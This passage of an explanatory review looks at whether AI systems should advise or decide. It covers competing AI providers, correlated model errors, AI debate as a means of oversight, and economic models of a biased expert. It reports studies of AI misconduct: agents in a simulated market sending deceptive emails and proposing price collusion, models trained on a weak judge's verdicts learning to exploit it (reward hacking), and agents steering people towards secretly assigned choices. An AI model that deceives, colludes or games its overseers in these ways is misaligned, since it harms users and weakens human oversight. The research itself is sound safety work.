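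In the film test, which used real ratings, the simple average of the variants did worse than the best single variant. Averaging should have worked well if the variants had erred independently around the viewers' tastes. They probably erred in the same direction, which the fitted weights could only partly correct.

The tests also measure a different error from the one in the theorems. They report average squared error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states, so halving the average does not necessarily make ε small.

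The opinion polls come closer to real diversity. Collina and colleagues took survey answers from individual Americans and from nine language models, and tested whether a mixture of the models could match each person. In the four groups of questions they present, each with a sample of 50 people, the best mixture was consistently closer to the person than the best single model was, and the fit generally improved as they added models. But a model's survey answers don't necessarily show what it would pursue as an adviser.

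They also computed equilibria of the game in which the decision-maker picks one system. These games used payoff tables, not language models, with up to five or six providers and a handful of states. The decision-maker's payoff never fell below the guarantee and was usually higher. It sometimes equalled the guarantee exactly, so the bound can't be improved in general. Adding a second provider made a significant difference in most cases.

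A separate argument for the condition is that if every company aims for the user's preferences and misses at random, the misses should average out. By Collina and colleagues' formula, about 2,120 independently trained systems are enough for a 95% chance of achieving ε = 0.05 with ten actions and 100 states. A market with half a dozen large providers can't rely on this, so its providers' interests would have to differ from the user's in different directions, as the drug companies' do.

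### Many users, one adviser, or a weak rival

Real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when providers can treat users differently, a many-user version of the condition guarantees every user a payoff close to the benchmark in every equilibrium. But if each provider has to offer everyone the same system, there can be an equilibrium in which no one learns anything.

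Their counterexample has two providers and two users. Each user can name the state, for a high payoff if correct, or abstain, for a small payoff. In one version, provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the state correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and each provider gets 2/3. A provider who told everyone the truth would get only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium.

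With personalised systems, provider 1 can inform user 1 without informing user 2, and provider 2 can do the reverse. Each does, so both users learn the state and each provider ends up with a payoff of 1/3. Competition hurts the providers and helps the users, much as price competition does.

Personalisation also protects existing users when a new one arrives. Without it, a provider may go silent to keep the newcomer uninformed. In one example, this reduces an existing user's payoff from 1 to 2/3. However, this paper's benchmark is weaker because it covers only information that all the relevant providers have. If one company's system has information that the others lack, the theorem doesn't ensure that anyone will receive it.

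*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines the case of an AI adviser with no rival. A person has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the adviser's objective is for her to guess "yes" as often as possible. Suppose the answer to one question is "yes" with probability 0.3. Without advice, she guesses "no" and is right 70% of the time. The adviser's best rule is to recommend "yes" whenever that is the answer and also in three sevenths of the other cases. She is willing to follow this advice, but she is still right 70% of the time.

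If the answers to the questions are unrelated, she never gains anything from the advice. If they are related, the system may have to reveal some information to persuade her, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that she can never do more than 50% better than she would without advice. In their best example, which has six related questions, she does about 26% better.

Adding an opposing sender doesn't always help. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two senders who report on a state that keeps switching between 0 and 1. They can't lie, but each can choose how often to report each value, within a budget. One wants the receiver to believe the state is 1, and the other wants her to believe it is 0, which she would also assume without any reports.

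The sender who favours 1 has to report some 0s, or the receiver will ignore its reports. If its opponent supplies those 0s, it can use more of its own budget to report 1s. An opponent with a small budget would therefore help the sender it is meant to counter, so it stays silent unless its budget is large. In a numerical example, the receiver's payoff would be 0.5 with perfect tracking and is 0.3 if she ignores all reports. Her payoff stays at 0.3 until the opponent's budget matches its rival's. It can then jump to 0.329, and it approaches 0.38 as the opponent's budget grows.

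The theorems of Collina and colleagues don't apply here, because neither sender cares at all whether the receiver is right. The receiver still gains when the opposing sender does speak up.

### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Competition can expose an adviser who conceals something a rival knows, but not a mistake that all the advisers make. The theorems compare the decision-maker's payoff with what an aligned system could achieve using the same information, so a shared mistake lowers both the benchmark and her payoff. If several systems honestly give her the same wrong answer, she might take their agreement as confirmation.

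Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

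On the Stanford data, coming from the same company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement between two models, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points more. Buying models from different companies may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. This problem could grow as models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

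Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

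Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to identify pairs that fail differently. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, on the principle that two texts with similar patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar fifth of pairs scored 0.167 for shared mistakes and the least similar fifth scored 0.086. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not separate the pairs in this way, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. A decision-maker could use the compression measure to choose her advisers, though even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

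Both studies measure mistakes about facts, but the condition on preferences is about the systems' aims. A system can get a date wrong even if its aims match its user's. But if similar training leads to similar mistakes, it might also lead to similar aims, which would undermine the argument from noise. Suppose the errors in the systems' aims have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging ten systems then reduces the variance of the error to 28% of its original level, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Adding more systems cannot reduce it below 20%.

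### Advisers that cooperate with one another

Advisers could also collude to mislead the decision-maker. When the condition holds exactly and there is only one decision-maker, they have little reason to do so. The weighted sum of their payoffs is highest when she knows the truth, so no other outcome is better for all of them, though side payments could change this if the weights are unequal. Collusion is more attractive when there are many users. In the personalisation example, the two providers would each double their payoff, from 1/3 to 2/3, by agreeing to tell the users nothing.

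The closest evidence on whether competing AI systems would try this comes from a simulated market. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses. The emails came from 20 year-long simulations covering 13 models. The agents were instructed to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

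A language model classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion against customers. Such emails appeared in every simulation. About 65% of them made false factual claims and about 21% involved collusion, so between 2% and 3% of all emails involved collusion. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed to a competitor running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they charge the same prices for snacks and water. It said that two other operators were already part of the discussions.

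Many of the false claims may have resulted from confusion. Among 218 misaligned emails with a readable summary of the agent's reasoning, only 33 showed explicit intent, mostly in cases of collusion. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so the true number could be higher. The classifications are also uncertain, since the researchers checked them against just 50 emails that one author had labelled. Classifiers from two other companies gave similar overall rates (11.5% and 10.4%).

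An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This suggests that misconduct can spread between systems, although the study is observational and can't establish the cause. More capable models were no more or less likely to send such emails, and they didn't single out weaker ones.

These competing agents could write to each other, and none of them was advising anyone. In Collina and colleagues' game, each system talks only to the decision-maker, who can enforce this by keeping the systems apart. Separation blocks explicit proposals like the one about snack prices, but it would do less against systems that behave alike without communicating, which seems most likely when they come from the same company. Li and colleagues tested whether agents from the same company sent each other more misaligned emails. They found no significant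 difference using their main classifier or one of two alternatives. With the other alternative, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.71 times as high between agents from the same company, and they regard the question as unresolved.

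## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

In an AI debate, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, defend different answers to a question over several turns, and a less capable judge decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. The designer sets the systems against each other, whereas rival companies' systems oppose each other only if their owners' interests differ.

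### The rules

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. Each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge then only has to assess the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

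The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues also hoped that systems trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. This makes it a weak baseline, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, however much the consultant knew. In *open consultancy*, the system chooses which answer to defend.

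### Rewarded for winning

In the standard model, the expert's preferred action depends on the state. A debater instead always does best when the judge chooses its answer, whether or not that answer is right. The debaters' interests are exactly opposed, so no agreement between them could benefit both within a single debate.

Opposition between debaters doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. Krishna and Morgan proved that two opposing extremists who speak in turn convey nothing through cheap talk. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds that babbling is also always an equilibrium in AI debate if messages cost nothing and debaters care only about the verdict.

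Debate therefore needs statements the judge can check, which cheap talk excludes. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image chose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. When the debate is in words, the judge has to check the claims, so the result depends on which claims the judge can check.

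### What the proofs establish

Theorists model the judge as a program that can run only quick checks. Such a judge can verify a single system's answer if it comes with a short proof. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle any problem in *PSPACE*, a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

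For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If those two figures add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then does the same for that half, and so on. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

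The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its protocols, the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, people could check a few sentences of a legal contract instead of the whole document. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check.

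A dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong. But Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To show which of these claims is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. Bob therefore loses the debate even though he knows there is an error.

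In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express doubt about Alice's argument without locating the error in it. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, the protocol rewards her in proportion to how far off his estimate was.

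Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten further claims in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a stability parameter of 4 (lower is more stable). If only 51% of the studies were favourable,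 one in 51 of those being wrong would be enough, and the parameter would be 51.

The protocol treats unstable arguments as failures even when they are correct. It also gives weak rewards for long arguments. The honest prover's guaranteed expected reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is the stability parameter and d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the first drug and about 1/7,000,000 for the second, out of a maximum of 1. Training could easily fail to pick up a signal that small. The original proof also contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

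Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that a judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. For a calculation that a circuit with s components can perform, log(s) + 3 bits of the debate are enough, or about 23 bits for a million components. The theorem assumes that the judge understands these bits, which takes a human judge more work than just reading them.

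These results all describe what debaters could do, but training may not lead them to do it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on what the debaters learn to minimise. If a debater who responds to proposals tries to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because in the worst case the proposer is always right and the responder always loses. In one example, debaters who minimise losses let many mistakes through, while debaters who minimise regret (the gap between what they achieved and what they could have achieved) let few through. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, and the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

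### Accuracy with and without debate

In the first experiments, people debated the answers to reading-comprehension questions. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates in which debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then had language models debate, again with the text hidden from the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*.

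Debate is obviously useful when a text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can show the judge the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. With weak models as judges, debate was better than assigned consultancy on every task. But it was consistently better than letting the judge answer alone only on the tasks with a hidden text.

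Recent experiments have mostly dropped the hidden text and measured how judges change their minds. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

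The "before" columns show accuracy without assistance.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.8% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
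| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | 72.3% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |

In both studies, people improved with debate but not with consultancy. The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the benefit, because the judges started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. A debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have produced about half of that gain. Rahman and colleagues' seven-point gain is more convincing because their judges started well above 50%.

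When Carro and colleagues pooled human judges' verdicts after the debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain.

Human judges are still open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tricks such as jargon and fallacies moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

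### Stronger debaters, weaker judges

Early evidence suggested that stronger debaters help the judge. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each speech and keeping the best. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reports that this raised the judge's accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the debaters' strength, though more modestly. In consultancy, however, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 results in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

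In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of capability more systematically. They gave language models Elo ratings, as used in chess, for debating and for judging, and compared these with the models' general ratings on a public leaderboard. On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at getting judges to accept false answers, perhaps because stronger models argue both sides better. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither debating nor judging ratings changed much with general rating.

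This is encouraging if the judge keeps improving, but less so if the judge is falling behind. Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how well weaker systems could supervise stronger ones, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player should win ten games out of eleven, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates for their three other oversight games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

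A judge may also need some minimum ability to benefit from a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this idea to a 2019 article by Irving and Amanda Askell. Carro and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since the small model Gemma 3 4B did much worse after reading a debate. But their human judges improved even though they also knew far less than the debaters, so a single scale of ability doesn't fully capture what makes a good judge.

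Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a better predictor. In their format, a strong model proposes a solution and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees. After further speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives results for eight combinations of models and tasks, five of which appear below.

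The scores run from 0 to 1 and weight the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The consultant in this comparison chose its own answer. "Solution only" means the judge saw the proposed solution without any argument about it. The last column gives the difference in ordinary accuracy.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Solve rate alone | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy |
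|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | +10.8 points |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | +7.6 |

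The size of the gap doesn't predict the benefit. Debate helped most on the logic puzzles, where the gap was widest, but it also helped the last pair, where it was narrowest. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in 31% under debate. With five pairs in the original study, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

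The successful judges' scores closely matched the critic's. The judge in the last pair also had a recall of only 0.466 when the critic was wrong, compared with 0.875 when the critic was right. Elasky and colleagues suspect that even these judges largely accept the critic's opinion without scrutiny. If so, the debate works partly by letting another copy of the stronger model decide, and a critic with its own aims could exploit that.

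The critic in this format does not have to disagree, and a commenter on the post objected that it is closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate. The critic's opening statement produced the whole benefit, and later turns added nothing, whereas in Krishna and Morgan's model of two biased experts it takes a rebuttal to reach full revelation. In some mathematics tests, the solution alone was at least as useful as a debate. The Qwen3-4B judge, for example, scored 0.625 with the solution alone and 0.575 after a debate.

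Results also vary with the format. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that an earlier version, in which both participants chose their own positions, did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible.

### Training with debate

These tests used models that had not been trained to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. A model trained to win debates may become more honest, or it may learn the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate.

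In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate training also makes the model itself more accurate. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as rewards. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, a copy of the model also wrote a critique, and was rewarded more when the judge had less confidence in the solution.

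In the baseline, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point advantage, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

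Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then widened the capability gap by using an even weaker judge. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, but letting the model rebut the critique offset the problem. Extra turns may therefore help in training even if they don't improve an individual verdict.

When critiques could be any length, they kept getting longer and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers had to limit them to 150 words. The paper also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the model became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

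### Debate compared with using the AI's answer

None of these experiments compares debate with full delegation, in which the decision-maker acts on the AI system's answer. They measure how often a judge is right about an answer, not how good the resulting decision is. For example, a judge who rejects a wrong answer avoids a mistake, but the task remains undone.

Elasky and colleagues published enough detail about the largest Qwen model's programming results to allow a rough comparison, if we assume that the decision-maker uses every solution the judge approves and does nothing otherwise.

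| Policy | Correct solution used | Wrong solution used | No solution used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model solves the task itself | 65.2% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Use every solution from the stronger model | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% |
| Use solutions approved after consultancy | 70.2% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Use solutions approved after debate | 70.3% | 8.7% | 21.0% |

Compared with full delegation, debate produces about 3 fewer correct solutions and about 18 fewer wrong ones per 100 tasks. Debate is the better policy if a wrong solution does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. If wrong solutions do no harm, delegation is better. The stronger model had no incentive to mislead, so the comparison covers honest mistakes but not the biases that cause losses under delegation in the standard model.

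The comparison also assumes that a debate takes place before each decision. But under Irving and colleagues' proposal, a system that acts in the world would have one debate per action during training and could afterwards act without debate. The decision-maker would then be delegating to a system whose aims the debates had helped to shape.

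## How the comparison changes as the expert knows more

In the standard model, the expert can distinguish states between 0 and 1 that all look the same to the decision-maker. The simplest way to represent a more capable expert, who can distinguish more states, is to draw the state uniformly from 0 to L and increase L, the *information range*, while keeping the bias b fixed. This fits an AI system that becomes more knowledgeable while its aims stay as far from the user's as before. The range also widens if the user's knowledge declines.

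### Losses over a wider range

The formulas for a range of 1 also work for a range of L after a change of units. Measured in units of L, the state lies between 0 and 1 and the bias is b/L. Losses are squared distances, so we multiply them by L² to convert them back to the original units. The loss is then L² × (b/L)² = b² under full delegation and L² × (b/L)(1 − b/L)/3 = b(L − b)/3 under the best mediation.

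The table applies the same step to the other arrangements, with b = 0.1. It is a calculation from the published formulas, not a result from any of the papers. N is the largest number of intervals that one-shot talk allows.

| Arrangement | Loss | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | L²/12 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 | 2.0833 | 8.3333 |
| Best one-shot talk | L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.0308 | 0.0637 | 0.1633 | 0.3301 |
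| Best mediation | b(L − b)/3 | 0.0300 | 0.0633 | 0.1633 | 0.3300 |
| Full delegation | b² | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Capped delegation | b² − 4b³/(3L) | 0.0087 | 0.0093 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |
| Informational control, single stage | about b²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Informational control, falling cutoffs (limit) | 4b³/(3L) | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Two opposing experts with rebuttal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

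As L grows from 1 to 10, the loss under mediation rises from 0.03 to 0.33. The loss under full delegation stays at 0.01, because an expert who is free to choose misses by b however much it knows. In one-shot talk, the number of credible intervals grows only with the square root of L. At L = 10 the expert can describe seven intervals instead of two, but their average width has grown from 0.5 to 1.4.

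Informational control and opposing experts remain competitive with delegation as the expert knows more. Rebuttal works for larger biases than before, because the two experts' biases can now add up to as much as L/2. But the formulas don't account for two problems. It is harder to limit what a more knowledgeable system learns, and two capable systems may make the same mistakes.

The calculation assumes a single question whose range grows. An expert might instead learn about more questions, each with a range of 1. Mediation would then leave a loss of 0.03 on each question and delegation 0.01, so the ratio would stay at three to one.

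Things that neither party knows add the same amount to every loss in this model if they are unrelated to what the expert knows, so they don't change the ranking of talk and delegation. This isn't true in every model. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) cites work in which such uncertainty makes the ranking ambiguous even when the bias is small.

### Two meanings of "competitive"

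Whether an AI system that only advises can compete with one that decides depends on the measure. The loss under the best mediation exceeds the loss under full delegation by b(L − 4b)/3, which grows from 0.02 at L = 1 to 0.32 at L = 10. By this measure, advice becomes less competitive as the system knows more.

The other measure is the share of the information's value that the decision-maker obtains. Without advice she loses L²/12, which full information would eliminate. Mediation removes a fraction (1 − 2b/L)² of that loss, and full delegation removes a fraction 1 − 12b²/L².

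| Share of the information's value | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mediation | 64% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Full delegation | 88% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The value of the information grows with the square of L, while the loss under mediation grows only in proportion to L. As L increases, the loss therefore gets larger in absolute terms but smaller as a share of the information's value, and by that second measure advice catches up with delegation.

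The share matters to someone choosing between AI advice and no AI, or to a government that wants to know how much of the benefit people would forgo if systems could only advise. At L = 10 they would forgo about 4%. The absolute difference matters when a rival delegates and the better performer takes the business, for example when two trading firms compete for the same deal. A rival with a loss of 0.01 beats a firm with a loss of 0.33, even though both have captured nearly all the available value.

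The two measures can lead to opposite policies. Suppose b = 0.1 and a decision-maker values staying in charge at 0.1 per decision. She should rely on advice at L = 1 and switch to delegation once L exceeds 3.4. If she is instead willing to give up 5% of the information's value to stay in charge, she should delegate at L = 1 and switch to advice once L exceeds about 7.6.

### A bias that changes or is unknown

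A system's aims may change as it becomes more capable. If better training reduces the bias b in proportion to 1/L, the loss from mediated advice levels off. With b = 0.1/L, that loss is 0.030 at L = 1 and 0.033 at L = 10. The loss from delegation falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the same range, but the difference between the two losses never exceeds 0.034.

If the bias grows in proportion to L, every loss grows in proportion to L² and the ranking stays the same. If the bias grows faster, full delegation eventually becomes worse than mediation. With b = 0.1L², this happens once L exceeds 2.5. At L = 3, full delegation gives a loss of 0.81, which is more than the 0.75 from ignoring the expert, while mediation gives 0.63 and capped delegation 0.49. At L = 5, the bias is half the range, and neither communication with this expert nor capped delegation is better than ignoring the expert.

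*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems became more prone to misalignment and deception when developers trained them with more computing power. This would be consistent with a growing bias, but the experiments don't measure whether the bias grows faster than the systems' knowledge.

If the decision-maker also does not know the bias, talk is better than delegation in the standard model, according to Garfagnini and colleagues' summary of a 2000 paper by Ottaviani. A simple case suggests why. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, only the expert knows which, and the expert asks for the action it wants. If it asks for 0.6, the state is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, so 0.6 is also the decision-maker's best choice.

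She can follow any request between 0.1 and L − 0.1. An expert who wants more than L − 0.1 asks for L − 0.1, and she follows that too, because the states that lead to this request average L − 0.1. The same holds at the bottom of the range. The expert has no reason to exaggerate, since an honest request gets it the action it wants or the nearest one available. Her loss is b² − 4b³/(3L), the same as under capped delegation, though she has made no promise to follow the expert.

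A bias the decision-maker can predict therefore harms communication more than an unpredictable bias of the same size. An AI system that errs in different directions on different questions would be a better adviser than one that is always biased in the same direction.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof pointed out that the gap between advice and delegation can disappear when the decision is yes or no. Garfagnini and colleagues analyze the choice to accept or reject a project. The expert sees an imperfect signal of the project's quality and gets an extra benefit b from accepting a good one, and so recommends acceptance on weaker evidence than the decision-maker would require.

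Suppose 40% of projects are good, a good project earns the decision-maker 1, a bad one loses her 1, and b is also 1. In the simplest version of the model, signals run from 0 to 1, and she would accept projects with signals of 0.6 or above if she could see them. The expert recommends accepting at 0.43 or above. She follows its recommendations because doing so earns her 0.131 per project, while always rejecting would earn her nothing. If she saw the signals herself, she would earn 0.160.

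She continues to follow the expert's recommendations until b reaches 5. Above that, following them would lose her money, so she does better to keep the decision and reject everything. Advice is therefore never worse than delegation here. An expert who can only say yes or no can't exaggerate by degrees, so better knowledge doesn't give delegation an advantage over advice.

### A decision-maker with information of her own

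Garfagnini and colleagues find that if the decision-maker also has a signal about the project, advice is strictly better than delegating the borderline cases to the expert. In those cases she could get the same outcome as delegation by following the expert's recommendation, but she can also ask how strong the expert's evidence is and weigh it against her own. Advice is also better than a rule that both must vote to accept the project, because an expert who knows the decision-maker can still reject it votes less cautiously.

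For decisions of degree, the comparison depends on who knows more. Suppose the right action is the sum of two unrelated numbers. Only the expert knows the first, which has range L, and only the decision-maker knows the second, which has range M. Harris and Raviv studied a model of this kind in 2005.

If she decides with the best mediated advice, her loss is b(L − b)/3. If the expert decides, she can tell it her number through a mediator, but she has a reason to understate it to offset the expert's bias. Her loss is then b² from the bias plus b(M − b)/3 from what she can't credibly convey. Comparing the two, delegation is better when

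L > M + 3b.

At b = 0.1, the expert should decide once its range exceeds the user's by more than 0.3. A user who knows as much as the system should therefore keep the decision, but she loses this advantage if the system keeps learning and she doesn't. Her own knowledge may also lead the expert to reveal less. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, in the uniform model, communication gets worse as the decision-maker's private signal about the state becomes more precise.

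### Decision-makers who follow their advisers

The decision-maker in the standard model discounts every report correctly. If she instead did whatever the expert asked, the expert would ask for θ + b, and her loss would be about b², as under full delegation. At L = 10, her loss would be 0.01 if she believed everything, compared with 0.33 when she discounts reports correctly. Believing the expert is therefore not harmful in itself in this model, but it gives the expert control of the decision. Economists say that such a person has *formal authority*, the right to decide, without *real authority*, the effective control over what happens.

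There is some evidence that people give up real authority to AI systems in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic trial in which AI agents helped people make research decisions. The experimenters had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests.

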